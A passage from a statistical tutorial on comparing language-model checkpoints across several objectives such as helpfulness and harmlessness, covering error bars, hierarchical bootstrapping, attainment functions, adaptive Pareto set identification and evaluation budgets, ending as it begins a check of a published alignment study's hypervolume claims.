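The result is also easy to test before we swap the halves. After making the choices on the first half, we compute one number per method for each prompt in the second half by averaging the chosen candidate's weighted score over the sets of weights. We can then subtract B's number from A's on each prompt and use the ordinary paired standard error. The test covers only the particular checkpoints compared.

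The method works less well for Chebyshev utilities and nIGD+. Both use nonlinear functions of the scores, so noise in the second half would bias them again. nIGD+ also needs targets from the true front, which we do not know.

Users of models such as MAESTRO enter their preference weights instead of picking a candidate from a list of estimated scores. We can then score each setting's responses with those weights and average the results, without splitting the prompts.

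## Drawing error bars and bootstrap fronts

Researchers usually plot a multi-objective comparison with one score on each axis and a curve through each method's settings. To show uncertainty, they may add error bars parallel to each axis, an ellipse around each point, or a shaded band around a curve averaged over seeds. Readers can easily draw the wrong conclusion about dominance from any of these, even when the standard errors are right.

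### Bars and ellipses

A 95% bar for helpfulness covers a model's true helpfulness in 95% of experiments, and the same goes for harmlessness. If the errors are independent, both bars cover their true values in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of experiments, and correlation between the errors can raise this to at most 95%. A plot of eleven settings has 22 bars, and if all their errors are independent, all 22 cover their true values in only 32% of experiments.

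A region for the pair has to be larger. We can lengthen each bar from 1.96 to 2.24 standard errors and use the rectangle they span, or we can draw an ellipse that takes the correlation into account. If z₁ and z₂ are the errors on the two objectives, measured in standard errors, and r is their correlation, the 95% ellipse contains every pair for which

(z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²) ≤ 5.99

For one model's averages, r is the correlation between its two scores across prompts. We use r = −0.65 because Lee and colleagues found a rank correlation of about that size between harmlessness and helpfulness.

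| Error in helpfulness | Error in harmlessness | Inside both bars | Inside the ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.8 | +1.8 | Yes | No |
| +2.2 | −2.2 | No | Yes |

When the errors in the two scores tend to have opposite signs, both scores are very unlikely to be far too high, but the error bars alone don't show this.

An ellipse is a poor test of dominance, though. Suppose we draw one around the paired difference between A and B and claim dominance only if both differences are positive everywhere inside it. The ellipse extends 2.45 standard errors from its center along each axis, so A needs a z-score above 2.45 on both objectives, while the min test requires only 1.645.

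Ellipses also need a good estimate of the correlation, which a few seeds can't provide. The table gives the half-width in standard errors when we estimate the spread from the seeds.

| Seeds | Bar for one objective | Ellipse for two objectives |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 28.2 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 5.05 |
| 10 | 2.26 | 3.17 |

With three seeds, an honest ellipse would usually be larger than the plot.

### Overlapping bars

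Suppose A scores 1.07 for helpfulness and B scores 1.00 on the same 2,000 prompts, and each model's scores have a standard deviation of 1.0. Their 95% error bars run from 1.026 to 1.114 and from 0.956 to 1.044, so they overlap. But if the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts, the paired difference of 0.07 has a standard error of 0.022 and a z-score of 3.1, which is strong evidence that A is more helpful.

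If two models were chosen in advance and their 95% bars do not overlap, the difference between them is significant whatever the correlation. This is because the standard error of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two standard errors.

Plotting the differences themselves is more useful. We choose one baseline, put it at the origin, and plot every other candidate's average paired difference from it. Candidates in the upper right quadrant scored higher than the baseline on both objectives. If we draw bars of 1.645 standard errors, a candidate passes the strict test against the baseline exactly when both its bars stay above zero. Each plot has only one baseline, so comparing two other candidates requires another plot.

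### Bands around an averaged front

Averaging fronts over seeds can produce a front that no training run could reach. Grunert da Fonseca, Fonseca and Hall (2001), in *Inferential performance assessment of stochastic optimisers and the attainment function*, point out that the average of non-dominated score vectors can lie beyond the true front if that front curves inward. For example, if a setting gives (4, 1) with half the seeds and (1, 4) with the other half, its average is (2.5, 2.5), which is unreachable if no model can score above 2 on both objectives.

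Another problem with a one-standard-deviation band is that its edges may not be possible fronts. Suppose one run produces models at (1, 5) and (3, 2), and another produces only (3, 2). For each run and each level of helpfulness, we take the best harmlessness among the models that are at least that helpful.

| Helpfulness | Run 1 | Run 2 | Mean | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
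| 0 to 1 | 5 | 2 | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The lower edge of the band rises from 1.4 to 2 as helpfulness increases. A front can't rise like this, since any model that reaches (3, 2) also dominates (1, 2). Both runs reached a harmlessness of at least 2 at every helpfulness up to 3, so the lower edge understates their harmlessness.

The result also depends on whether we average harmlessness at fixed helpfulness or helpfulness at fixed harmlessness. *Random Pareto front surfaces* (2024) treats the objectives alike by measuring how far each front extends from the reference point along every ray into the positive quadrant. Taking the mean or a quantile, such as the median, of these lengths over runs always gives a valid front, but the edges of a standard-deviation band around the mean may not be valid fronts.

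Quantile bands avoid that problem, but they are pointwise. A band that contains 95% of fronts along each ray separately will contain far fewer than 95% of fronts along their whole length, for the same reason that 22 error bars are rarely all correct.

### The bootstrap, step by step

The bootstrap lets us carry uncertainty in the scores through to the front and the hypervolume without a formula for either. Because the data have several levels, we resample each level in turn, which is called a hierarchical bootstrap:

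1. Draw as many training seeds as there are, at random with repeats allowed. If the two methods' runs are matched, keep each pair together. Skip this step for claims about particular checkpoints.
2. Draw n prompts from the n prompts in the same way, and use the same draw for every model. If prompts come in conversations, draw whole conversations.
3. For each drawn prompt and each model, draw K of its K responses, keeping a response's scores on all objectives together.
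4. Average the scores to get one score vector per candidate in each drawn run. Recompute the front and the hypervolume, with the original reference point.
5. Repeat several thousand times.

The second step preserves the pairing between models, and the third preserves the correlation between objectives.

Step 3 is often unnecessary. Each prompt's average already includes the random variation in its responses, so resampling prompts covers that variation, and resampling responses too counts part of it again. With two responses per prompt, the response variance is counted about 1.5 times, and with many it is counted almost twice, which makes the intervals too wide. If a claim concerns only these exact prompts, we should skip step 2 and keep step 3. The intervals are then too narrow when there are few responses per prompt. With two, resampling reproduces on average only half of the response variance.

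We can report three results from the resamples: how often each candidate is on the front, how often A dominates B, and an interval for the difference in hypervolume. For the interval, we calculate both methods' hypervolumes in each resample, averaging over the drawn runs if the claim is about methods, and subtract one from the other. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these differences are the interval's endpoints.

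*Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (Budszuhn, Krallmann and Horn, 2025) also estimates a probability of dominance from bootstrap averages, and uses it to guide further evaluations. The method resamples each candidate's evaluations separately, then compares every resampled average of one candidate with every resampled average of the other. Separate resampling suits their problem, where the evaluations are independent, but it would discard the pairing between scores when all the models answer the same prompts.

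### Why the frequency of dominance is not a p-value

In the earlier example, A led B by 0.08 on helpfulness and 0.02 on harmlessness, each with a standard error of 0.03. If the errors are independent, A would dominate B in about 74% of resamples. This frequency matches the posterior probability we calculated with a flat prior, and is best treated as an approximation of that probability.

A p-value is the probability of evidence at least this strong if A does not dominate B, so we have to calculate it from a distribution in which that holds. The bootstrap instead centers its resamples on the observed differences. We can see how far the two diverge by giving A a z-score of 1.7 on every objective, with independent errors.

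| Objectives | A dominates in | One minus this frequency | p-value of the min test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5% of resamples | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 91.3% | 0.087 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 79.6% | 0.204 | 0.045 |

Treating one minus the frequency as a p-value would be too cautious here, but with few seeds it can be far too lenient. Suppose A and B are equally harmless on average over training runs, A is far more helpful, and we have three matched pairs of runs and unlimited prompts. A has a 1 in 8 chance of coming out more harmless in all three pairs. If it does, it also comes out ahead in every resample, so the bootstrap frequency of dominance is 100%. A researcher who took this as p < 0.001 would make a false claim at least 12.5% of the time.

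A candidate that is on the front in few bootstrap resamples is not necessarily dominated. With the ten identical models from our earlier example, the average resampled front holds 2.9 of them, as does the average observed front. Each model is therefore on the front in about 29% of resamples on average, although all ten belong there.

### Where the bootstrap fails

As we proved in the last section, noise inflates the hypervolume of nearly tied candidates, and the bootstrap adds more noise to scores that are already noisy. Suppose two candidates both have estimated scores of (1, 1), and resampling moves each score up or down by 0.2 with equal probability. The observed hypervolume is 1.00, but the bootstrap average is 1.19. For estimated scores of (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2), the same noise never reverses the candidates' order on either objective, so the observed hypervolume and the bootstrap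 average are both 1.28.

With more ties, the interval can miss the observed value. If eleven settings all have estimated scores of (1, 1), the 95% percentile interval runs from 1.28 to 1.44, although the observed hypervolume is 1.00. The bootstrap relies on the statistic changing smoothly with the scores, but hypervolume changes slope abruptly where two candidates tie.

The standard remedy is to treat the gap between the bootstrap average and the observed value as an estimate of the bias, and subtract it:

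corrected value = 2 × observed value − bootstrap average

| Estimated scores | Observed | Bootstrap average | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.19 | 0.81 |
| (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2) | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

Neither correction is satisfactory. In the first row, 0.81 is less than the area a single candidate at (1, 1) covers. In the second row, the correction is zero, which is right if the candidates really differ. But two identical models with true scores of (1, 1) would produce these estimates one time in eight, and their true hypervolume is 1.00.

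Over many experiments on those identical models, the observed hypervolume averages 1.19, the bootstrap average 1.28 and the corrected value 1.10, so the correction removes about half the bias. With normally distributed errors, it removes about 41%. Authors should print the observed hypervolume next to the bootstrap average. A visible gap between them suggests that the candidates are nearly tied, in which case the interval is unreliable. When we compare two methods, the inflation cancels only if one method's settings are about as close together as the other's.

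The second failure comes from having few seeds. Budszuhn and colleagues note that the ordinary bootstrap understates the variance of an average of N observations by a factor of N/(N − 1), and that three observations give only ten distinct resamples. With three matched seeds and unlimited prompts, a resample has a 1/27, or 3.7%, chance of drawing the seed with the lowest difference all three times. This is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts from each tail, so the interval runs from the lowest of the three differences to the highest. If the differences are distributed symmetrically, that range contains the true average only 75% of the time.

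Five seeds are better but still too few. For the five hypervolume differences in the last section, Student's t distribution gave an interval from 0.08 to 0.72. Resampling the same five differences gives a narrower interval, from 0.20 to 0.60.

Budszuhn and colleagues correct the variance by stretching each observation's deviation from the average by √(N/(N − 1)). When a candidate has very few evaluations, they also borrow deviations from other candidates, assuming all have the same variance. Stretching does not account for how imprecisely three runs estimate the variance. Borrowing could help if each preference setting has its own training runs, but it adds little if one model serves all eleven settings, because a lucky seed may then shift them all together.

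For most studies it is safer to bootstrap only the prompts, where there are thousands of observations, and to use Student's t distribution for the seeds.

### The attainment function

If each method has several training runs, we can avoid averaging fronts and ask instead how often a run reaches a given pair of scores. A run attains a goal z if at least one of its candidates scores at least as high as z on every objective. The attainment function is

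α(z) = P(a run attains z)

and the empirical attainment function estimates it by the share of runs that attain z. Grunert da Fonseca and colleagues developed its theory, building on work by Fonseca and Fleming in 1996. They show that it plays the role of a mean for random fronts.

*HW-GPT-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for comparing language-model architectures on performance and hardware efficiency, uses the function to summarize searches repeated with different seeds. It argues that overlaying all the fronts does not adequately show how they vary.

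Suppose three training runs give these candidates, with the reference point at (0, 0):

| Run | Candidates | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 4) and (4, 2) | 12 |
| 2 | (3, 3) | 9 |
| 3 | (1, 4) and (4, 1) | 7 |

We can then draw the boundary of the region that a given number of runs attain.

| Attained by | Corners of the boundary | Area |
|---|---|---|
| At least one run | (2, 4), (3, 3), (4, 2) | 13 |
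| At least two runs | (1, 4), (2, 3), (3, 2), (4, 1) | 10 |
| All three runs | (1, 3), (3, 1) | 5 |

The middle boundary is the median front, or 50%-attainment surface. Two of its corners, (2, 3) and (3, 2), don't match any model's scores, but at least half the runs did at least that well. Unlike an averaged front, it can't include a goal that no run reached. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Search-Based Software Engineering for Software Product Lines* (2014) suggests also plotting the 25% and 75% surfaces as quartile fronts. With five seeds, the only levels are 20%, 40% and so on, so quartiles would be very rough.

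The runs' scores still contain measurement noise. If a method's settings are nearly tied, each run's front lies too far out, and so does the median front.

### Testing for a difference in attainment

Fonseca, Grunert da Fonseca and Paquete (2005), in *Exploring the Performance of Stochastic Multiobjective Optimisers with the Second-Order Attainment Function*, test whether two methods have the same attainment function:

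1. For every goal, calculate the share of A's runs and the share of B's runs that attain it. Record the largest difference between the shares.
2. Pool all the runs, divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculate the largest difference again.
3. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give a difference at least as large as the real one.

The test uses only the largest difference across all goals, so it needs no separate correction for the number of goals. However, it needs enough runs to produce a small p-value. With three seeds per method, there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs into two groups, and swapping the groups gives the same difference, so the p-value cannot be below 2/20, or 10%. With four seeds per method, the minimum is 2/70, or about 2.9%.

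A significant result shows only that the methods differ somewhere. To find out which is better, Fonseca and colleagues plot the goals where the difference exceeds the critical value and check which method attains them more often. If the result is not significant, the methods may still differ in ways that the attainment function does not record, because it treats each goal separately.

For example, suppose half of method A's runs produce a single model at (4, 1) and the other half a single model at (1, 4). Half of method B's runs produce both of these models, and the other half produce a single model at (1, 1). The two methods have identical attainment functions and the same average hypervolume, 4. But half of B's runs give a user both the helpful model and the harmless one to choose from, and none of A's runs do.

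The second-order attainment function records this by giving the probability that one run attains two goals together. For (4, 1) and (1, 4), that probability is 0 for A and 50% for B. Fonseca and colleagues apply both tests to a pair of genetic algorithms, only one of which has a mechanism that keeps solutions spread out, and to a pair of local searches that consider different numbers of changes at each step.

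| Comparison | Runs per algorithm | Test | Largest difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithms | 21 | Single goals | 0.571 | 0.091 |
| Genetic algorithms | 21 | Pairs of goals | 0.762 | 0.016 |
| Local searches | 25 | Single goals | 0.680 | 0.004 |
| Local searches | 25 | Pairs of goals | 0.840 | 0.002 |

The algorithm with the spreading mechanism was more likely to attain the pairs of goals responsible for the significant result. In the first row, one algorithm attained some goal in 12 more of its 21 runs than the other did, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level. In a language-model study with five seeds per method, the test will detect only very large differences.

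### The Vorob'ev expectation and deviation

The attainment function gives a family of fronts, but a paper may have room for only one. *Level sets estimation and Vorob'ev expectation of random compact sets* (2010) notes that there is no standard definition of the average of a random shape. The Vorob'ev expectation is one choice, and Binois, Ginsbourger and Roustant adapted it to Pareto fronts in *Quantifying uncertainty on Pareto fronts with Gaussian Process conditional simulations* (2015). They had too few evaluations to know the front well, so they simulated many fronts consistent with the data and summarized those.

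To find it, we calculate the average hypervolume of the runs, then choose the attainment level whose region has that hypervolume. In our example the average is 9.33. With so few runs, no level matches exactly, and the closest is the median front, with an area of 10. The level need not be 50%, and it can change with the reference point because the hypervolumes depend on that point.

The Vorob'ev deviation measures how much the runs vary around this front. For each run, we find the area that belongs to the run's region or the expectation's region but not both, then average these areas over the runs. In the example, the areas are 2, 3 and 3, so the deviation is 2.67. A low value means the runs cover nearly the same region.

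The standard deviation of hypervolume can miss differences in the trade-offs that runs offer. If one run produces a single model at (1.2, 0.8) and another a single model at (0.8, 1.2), both have hypervolume 0.96, so the standard deviation is zero. The Vorob'ev deviation reflects the difference and is 0.32, a third of the hypervolume.

We can also map where the two regions differ. *Stochastic Multi-objective Optimization on a Budget* (2017), which applies the method to steel wire manufacturing, calculates the probability that each point belongs to only one of them. This is 1 − α(z) for points inside the expectation and α(z) for points outside it. Unlike a band of constant width, a plot shaded by this probability shows which parts of a front are well established.

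moocore's *Empirical Attainment Function (EAF)* documentation lists routines for attainment functions with two or three objectives, for differences between two methods, and for the Vorob'ev expectation and deviation. The same routines accept bootstrap fronts in place of training runs, which is useful when there is only one checkpoint per setting. The result then describes uncertainty about those checkpoints, and near ties make the Vorob'ev expectation too large, just as they inflate the bootstrap average.

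## Deciding where to spend further evaluations

The smaller the difference between two models, the more prompts we need to detect it. If we fix the number of prompts in advance and test one objective, that number is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / Δ²

Here Δ is the true difference we want to detect and σ is the standard deviation of the paired differences. z_α is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level, and z_β is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The table uses σ = 1.0.

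| True difference | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 155 |
| 0.1 | 620 |
| 0.05 | 2,470 |
| 0.025 | 9,890 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many prompts. Correcting for many candidates increases the number further. With the threshold of 3.26 for all dominance relations among ten candidates, detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 6,700 prompts.

Most candidates don't need this much precision. Suppose two of ten checkpoints differ by only 0.05, while each of the other eight trails some rival by 0.2. Running 2,470 prompts on all ten takes 24,700 responses. Running 2,470 on each of the close pair and 155 on each of the others takes only 6,180. We don't know in advance which candidates are close, so we have to use early scores to decide where to spend the remaining evaluations.

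### Why ordinary tests fail after adaptive stopping

The simplest adaptive plan is to score a batch of prompts, test for a difference, and stop if the result is significant. This makes false findings much more common. Suppose A and B are equally good and we declare a difference as soon as the z-score passes 1.96 in either direction. With equal batches, the chance of a false finding depends on how often we check:

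| Number of checks | Chance of a false finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 50 | 32% |

Each check gives noise another chance to cross the threshold, and we stop at the first crossing. If we kept checking forever, we would eventually find a "significant" difference between any two identical models. With ten equally spaced checks, raising the threshold to 2.56 at every check brings the overall false positive rate back to 5%.

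Adaptive stopping also biases the scores. Suppose we score a checkpoint on 200 prompts, drop it if it averages below the baseline, and otherwise score 200 more. If the checkpoint is exactly as good as the baseline, its final average will be about 0.014 too low, because a low first average becomes the final score, while a high one is averaged with new scores that tend to lower it. Fixing the total number of responses in advance doesn't remove this bias if early scores determine how many each candidate gets.

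One solution is again to choose candidates in the adaptive stage and then test them on a fixed number of new prompts. The other is to use confidence intervals that remain valid however often we look at them, as several of the algorithms below do.

### How hard a candidate is to classify

A multi-armed bandit is a set of options, called arms, whose average payoffs we can learn only by sampling them. In Pareto set identification, each draw from an arm returns a score on every objective, and the task is to find the arms on the true Pareto front. For language models, an arm is a checkpoint and a draw is its scored response to a random prompt. An algorithm needs rules for choosing the next arm, stopping, and deciding which set to report. In the fixed-confidence version, the probability that the reported set is wrong must be at most δ, which we choose in advance.

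The number of draws depends mainly on each candidate's gap, which measures how hard it is to classify. For a dominated candidate, the gap is the smallest amount we would have to add to all its scores to put it on the front:

Δᵢ = max over front candidates j of [ min over objectives k of (μⱼₖ − μᵢₖ) ]

where μᵢₖ is candidate i's true mean on objective k. For a candidate on the front, we calculate two quantities and take the smaller:

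- how close it is to dominating, or being dominated by, another candidate on the front
- the smallest value, over all dominated candidates, of that candidate's own gap plus its largest lead over the front candidate (or zero if it has no lead).

We can calculate the gaps for P, Q and R with two dominated candidates, S from the first section and a new one, U.

| Candidate | True scores | Status | Gap | 1 / gap² |
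|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (1, 4) | On the front | 1 | 1 |
| Q | (3, 3) | On the front | 0.1 | 100 |
| R | (4, 1) | On the front | 1 | 1 |
| S | (2.9, 2.9) | Dominated by Q | 0.1 | 100 |
| U | (2, 1.5) | Dominated by Q | 1 | 1 |

Q's gap is as small as S's because showing that Q dominates S requires knowing both models' scores precisely. The number of draws a candidate needs is roughly proportional to 1/gap², so Q and S account for 200 of the total 203. If we sampled all five candidates equally, each would need as many draws as the hardest one, and the total would be 500.

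### Adaptive Pareto Exploration

Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2023), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Relaxed Pareto Set Identification*, turn this idea into an algorithm called Adaptive Pareto Exploration. It keeps a confidence interval for the difference between every pair of candidates on every objective, and repeats these steps:

1. Set aside the candidates that the intervals already place on the front. Among the rest, pick the one with the best chance of being on the front, using the optimistic end of each interval.
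2. Pick the rival most likely to dominate it.
3. Draw another response from whichever of the two has fewer so far.
4. Stop when the intervals show, for every candidate, either that it is on the front or that a rival dominates it.

In our example, this would soon settle P and R and then spend most of its draws on Q and S.

With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain the true values at every step, so researchers can check the results after each response and choose whether to stop or continue. This guarantee requires wider intervals. With five candidates, two objectives and 2,000 responses each, they are roughly twice as wide as Bonferroni intervals for a single check, and narrowing them to the same width takes about four times as many responses.

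Kone and colleagues also prove a limit on the number of draws. With K candidates, D objectives and normally distributed scores whose standard deviation is at most 1, the total is at most

Σᵢ (88 / Δᵢ²) × log[ (2K(K − 1)D / δ) × log(12e / Δᵢ) ]

with probability at least 1 − δ. For our five candidates and δ = 0.1, this comes to about 150,000 draws, nearly all for Q and S. By comparison, a fixed one-sided test of whether Q beats S by 0.1 on one objective would need about 1,240 independent responses from each. The bound shows how the cost grows as gaps shrink, but it is far too pessimistic for planning a budget.

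Their simulations give a better idea of how many draws are typically needed. In one set, they generated 2,000 random problems, each with five candidates and pass-or-fail scores. They compared their algorithm with a racing algorithm, which samples all undecided candidates equally and drops each one once its status is clear. The table shows the average number of draws.

| Objectives | Find one front candidate | Find up to two | Find the whole front | Find the whole front by racing |
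|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 811 | 39,530 | 150,844 | 190,625 |
| 4 | 214 | 6,410 | 124,001 | 157,584 |
| 8 | 119 | 204 | 20,336 | 27,270 |

Adaptive Pareto Exploration used 20% to 25% fewer draws than racing. Problems with eight objectives were the easiest, probably because nearly all of the five candidates were on the front and each clearly led on at least one objective. The simulations used narrower intervals than the proof requires, so the proven error rate doesn't strictly apply to them, but the observed error rate stayed below the 10% target.

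### Relaxing the goal

Finding the exact front can take unlimited data. If two checkpoints are identical, their gaps are zero and the algorithm may never stop. Kone and colleagues therefore allow three weaker goals:

- **Extra near-misses.** The reported set contains the whole front and may also contain candidates that would join it if all their scores rose by a tolerance ε₁. All the results in the table allow a tolerance of 0.005.
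- **Fewer near-duplicates.** The set may leave out a front candidate if it includes another that would beat it on every objective after gaining ε₂ on each.
- **At most k candidates.** The algorithm may stop once it has found k candidates on the front, to within ε₁.

In simulations with five candidates and two objectives, allowing near-duplicates to drop out cut the number of draws by up to 86%, while the reported set still contained over 90% of the front. A developer who plans to offer users three models only needs to find three good ones, not classify every candidate.

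Researchers should set these tolerances in advance, as with a non-inferiority margin, but they don't have to commit to one goal. Because the intervals are valid throughout the experiment, researchers can track several values of k or ε₂ and stop when any of the results is good enough.

### Later algorithms for the same task

Several later papers use the same benchmark, a simulation based on a trial of Covid-19 boosters. It compares 20 vaccination strategies on three measures of immune response, and two of the strategies are on the front. *Sequential Learning of the Pareto Front for Multi-objective Bandits* (Crepon, Garivier and Koolen, 2024) adapts the Track-and-Stop method to finding the front. The method uses the current estimates to look for the allocation that would most quickly rule out every set of true means with a different front, and it revises the allocation as data arrive.

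Their method needed 17,909 draws on average at δ = 0.1, against about 39,000 for Adaptive Pareto Exploration, but it also used a less strict stopping threshold, so the two figures are not directly comparable. It made no mistakes in 2,000 runs, which suggests that even this threshold was very cautious. Their lower bound implies that any method with a 10% error rate needs at least about 3,700 draws on average.

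In *Pareto Set Identification With Posterior Sampling*, Kone, Jourdan and Kaufmann (2024) draw many plausible sets of true means from a posterior distribution widened for safety and stop when every draw gives the same front. Their method took an average of 20,456 samples at δ = 0.1. In tests at δ = 0.01 and 0.001, they also gave Adaptive Pareto Exploration a less strict threshold, and it did slightly better than their method on average. The threshold therefore probably accounts for much of Adaptive Pareto Exploration's apparent disadvantage against Track-and-Stop.

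Unlike the other two algorithms, posterior sampling can use correlations between objectives. On one problem with five candidates, a strong negative correlation cut the number of draws by up to a factor of three compared with no correlation. This could matter for helpfulness and harmlessness, although for paired comparisons the relevant correlation is between the paired differences.

A developer may also want to exclude any model below a minimum level of harmlessness. *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback* (Kone, Kaufmann and Richert, 2025) studies how to find the front among the candidates that meet such requirements. Finding all the acceptable candidates before comparing them can waste a lot of data. Suppose a candidate's harmlessness is 0.01 below the minimum and an acceptable rival beats it by 0.3 on both objectives. With a standard deviation of 1.0, showing that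 the candidate misses the minimum takes about 62,000 prompts, while detecting a deficit of 0.3 on one objective takes about 70.

Their algorithm can reject a candidate for either reason, so it can avoid the question that would take more samples to answer. In a simulation of an arthritis trial where the 75 mg dose was close to the minimum requirements but worse than the 150 mg dose, it needed fewer samples than the two-stage approach or racing.

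### Working with a fixed budget

The booster trial had 2,883 participants, so these stopping rules would have needed 6 to 14 times as many people. Language models are easier to sample than trial participants, and 39,000 responses split across 20 checkpoints is 1,950 each, about the size of an ordinary test set. Still, many teams have a fixed budget and want the most accurate Pareto front it allows.

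*Bandit Pareto Set Identification* (Kone, Kaufmann and Richert, 2024) introduces Empirical Gap Elimination, which works in rounds. In each round it samples all remaining candidates equally and estimates their gaps. It then uses the current observed front to classify the candidates with the largest estimated gaps, and stops sampling them. One version removes a single candidate per round, and another removes half.

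The algorithm removes the easiest candidates first, and the order matters. If it removed Q before S, no remaining candidate would dominate S, and S would wrongly appear to be on the front. The proof shows that when the estimates are accurate enough, the algorithm removes every dominated candidate before the rival that dominates it by the most.

The probability of any mistake falls exponentially with the number of draws, T. For scores with a standard deviation of 1, the main term in the bound is exp(−T / 144C), where C depends on the gaps and the method. In our example, C is about 357 for the version that eliminates one candidate per round and 500 for equal sampling. Adding 15 easy candidates with gaps of 1 raises C to about 620 for elimination and 2,000 for equal sampling. Adaptive allocation therefore helps most when there are many candidates and only a few are close.

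Both versions clearly beat equal sampling in all the experiments, including those on the booster data (2,500 draws) and on 206 hardware designs (5,000 draws). Neither was consistently better than the other. A fixed-budget version of Adaptive Pareto Exploration also did well when the researchers supplied the problem's difficulty, but it failed badly when it had to estimate the difficulty from the data.

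Ranking and selection, a branch of simulation research, studies the same allocation problem. For a single objective, a standard rule called optimal computing budget allocation samples each inferior candidate in proportion to (σ/δ)², where δ is now the amount by which it trails the best. The best candidate takes part in every comparison, so it gets the square root of the sum of the others' squared shares if all the standard deviations are equal. Suppose we have 10,000 responses and three candidates trail the best by 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2:

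| Candidate | Relative share | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 16.5 | 4,400 |
| Trails by 0.05 | 16 | 4,260 |
| Trails by 0.1 | 4 | 1,070 |
| Trails by 0.2 | 1 | 270 |

In practice, we start with the same small number of evaluations for each candidate, estimate the differences, and update the budget shares after each batch. A multi-objective version compares each candidate with the rival most likely to dominate it, on the objective where that rival's lead is least certain. Hunter and colleagues survey several such methods, which are usually designed to keep the chance of misclassification low within the budget, without guaranteeing a stated error rate.

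### Searching for new candidates

So far the list of candidates has been fixed. When researchers blend existing models, they can create a new candidate just by changing the blending weights, so they have to choose between scoring a new blend and rescoring an old one.

This choice arises constantly in evolutionary algorithms because they keep the best candidates and combine them to make new ones. A candidate with a lucky score can survive for many generations and pass on its settings. Budszuhn and colleagues rescore a candidate only if its bootstrap probability of dominating some member of the observed front is neither very low nor very high, so clear failures and clear successes use no more of the budget.

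In simulations with 50,000 evaluations, they compared this method with three alternatives: giving every candidate a fixed number of evaluations, repeatedly rescoring the observed front (the "rolling tide" algorithm), and applying a group of rules based on a candidate's rank, its standard error or the stage of the search. The table shows how often each came first, calculated from their published counts.

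| Method | Normal noise | Skewed noise | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap probability | 28% | 33% | 36% |
| Rolling tide | 31% | 17% | 24% |
| Fixed number | 14% | 45% | 35% |
| Other rules | 27% | 5% | 6% |

The fixed-number approach did best with skewed noise because that noise could make a candidate look only slightly better than it was. An average over hundreds of prompts has nearly normal error, so the first column is the most relevant to language models. In that column, three of the approaches performed similarly and the fixed-number approach did worst. All the simulations used noise of constant size, so they don't show what happens when some candidates' scores vary more than others'.

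Bayesian optimization chooses new candidates by fitting a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the scores of untested settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. A common rule, expected hypervolume improvement, picks the setting expected to add the most hypervolume to the current front.

With noisy scores, this rule has a serious problem if it treats the observed front as the true one. Suppose Q's true scores are (3, 3) but noise raises its observed scores to (3.4, 3.4). A new setting with true scores (3.2, 3.2) would add 0.84 to the true hypervolume of P, Q and R. But Q's inflated scores appear to dominate it, so the rule assigns it no expected gain. The search then tries to improve on the inflated scores instead of the true ones.

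Noisy expected hypervolume improvement averages over what the true front might be:

1. Draw plausible true scores for all the tested settings and the proposed one from the statistical model. Draw them jointly, because similar settings tend to have similar scores.
2. Find the front of the tested settings in this draw, and calculate how much hypervolume the proposed setting adds.
3. Repeat many times and average the gains.
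4. Test the setting with the largest average gain.

If the model assigns equal probability to (3, 3) and (3.4, 3.4) for Q, the proposed setting's average gain is 0.42 instead of zero, so the search may still try it. The 2021 paper that introduced the method, *Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement*, reports that it was substantially more robust to noise than earlier methods. The method also greatly reduced the computation needed to choose many settings at once.

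For blended models, the method is most promising when there are only a few weights to choose and the scores change smoothly with them. It does not guarantee that the final front is correct, so the chosen models still need scoring on new prompts.

### Prompts, seeds and scorers

Most of these algorithms assume that different candidates' draws are independent, so they don't benefit from pairing. We can keep the pairing by putting the prompts in one random order and giving each candidate its next prompt from that list. If A has 800 responses and B has 1,200, they share the first 800 prompts, so we can compare them on those. We then need confidence intervals for the paired differences that are valid at every step.

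Training seeds are much harder to fit into this framework. If the claim is about training methods, each draw has to include a new training run, and nobody can afford thousands of those. What we can do is balance the number of runs against the number of prompts per run. If each matched pair of runs gets its own new prompts, the best number of prompts per pair is

m = (σ(prompt) / σ(seed)) × √(cost of training the pair / cost of scoring one prompt)

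where σ(prompt) is the standard deviation of the paired differences within a pair of runs. Suppose it is 1.0, the seed standard deviation is 0.05, and training a pair costs as much as scoring 10,000 prompts. Then m = 20 × 100 = 2,000. Each pair's estimate has a variance of 0.0025 + 0.0005 = 0.003, so detecting a true difference of 0.05 takes about eight pairs, or a few more once we allow for estimating the variance from so few runs. If training costs a hundred times as much, m rises to 20,000, but we would still need about seven pairs.

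None of these methods removes scorer bias, and adaptive allocation can make it matter more because it directs most evaluations to the closest comparisons, where even a small bias can reverse the result. Once the difference in scores is only a few hundredths of a point, rescoring the existing responses with a different reward model is usually more informative than generating thousands of new ones.

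## Checking a published claim: a 2026 alignment study

Lee and colleagues report that MAESTRO has the highest mean hypervolume over five seeds on all three pairs of objectives in their results table. The published means and standard deviations are enough to test this claim, but we can only partly determine from them whether MAESTRO dominates its rivals, which is a separate claim.

### The method and the evaluation

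MAESTRO trains one language model by reinforcement learning, with the preference weights written into the prompt. During training, an adversary keeps shifting the choice of weights toward the preferences the model currently serves worst.

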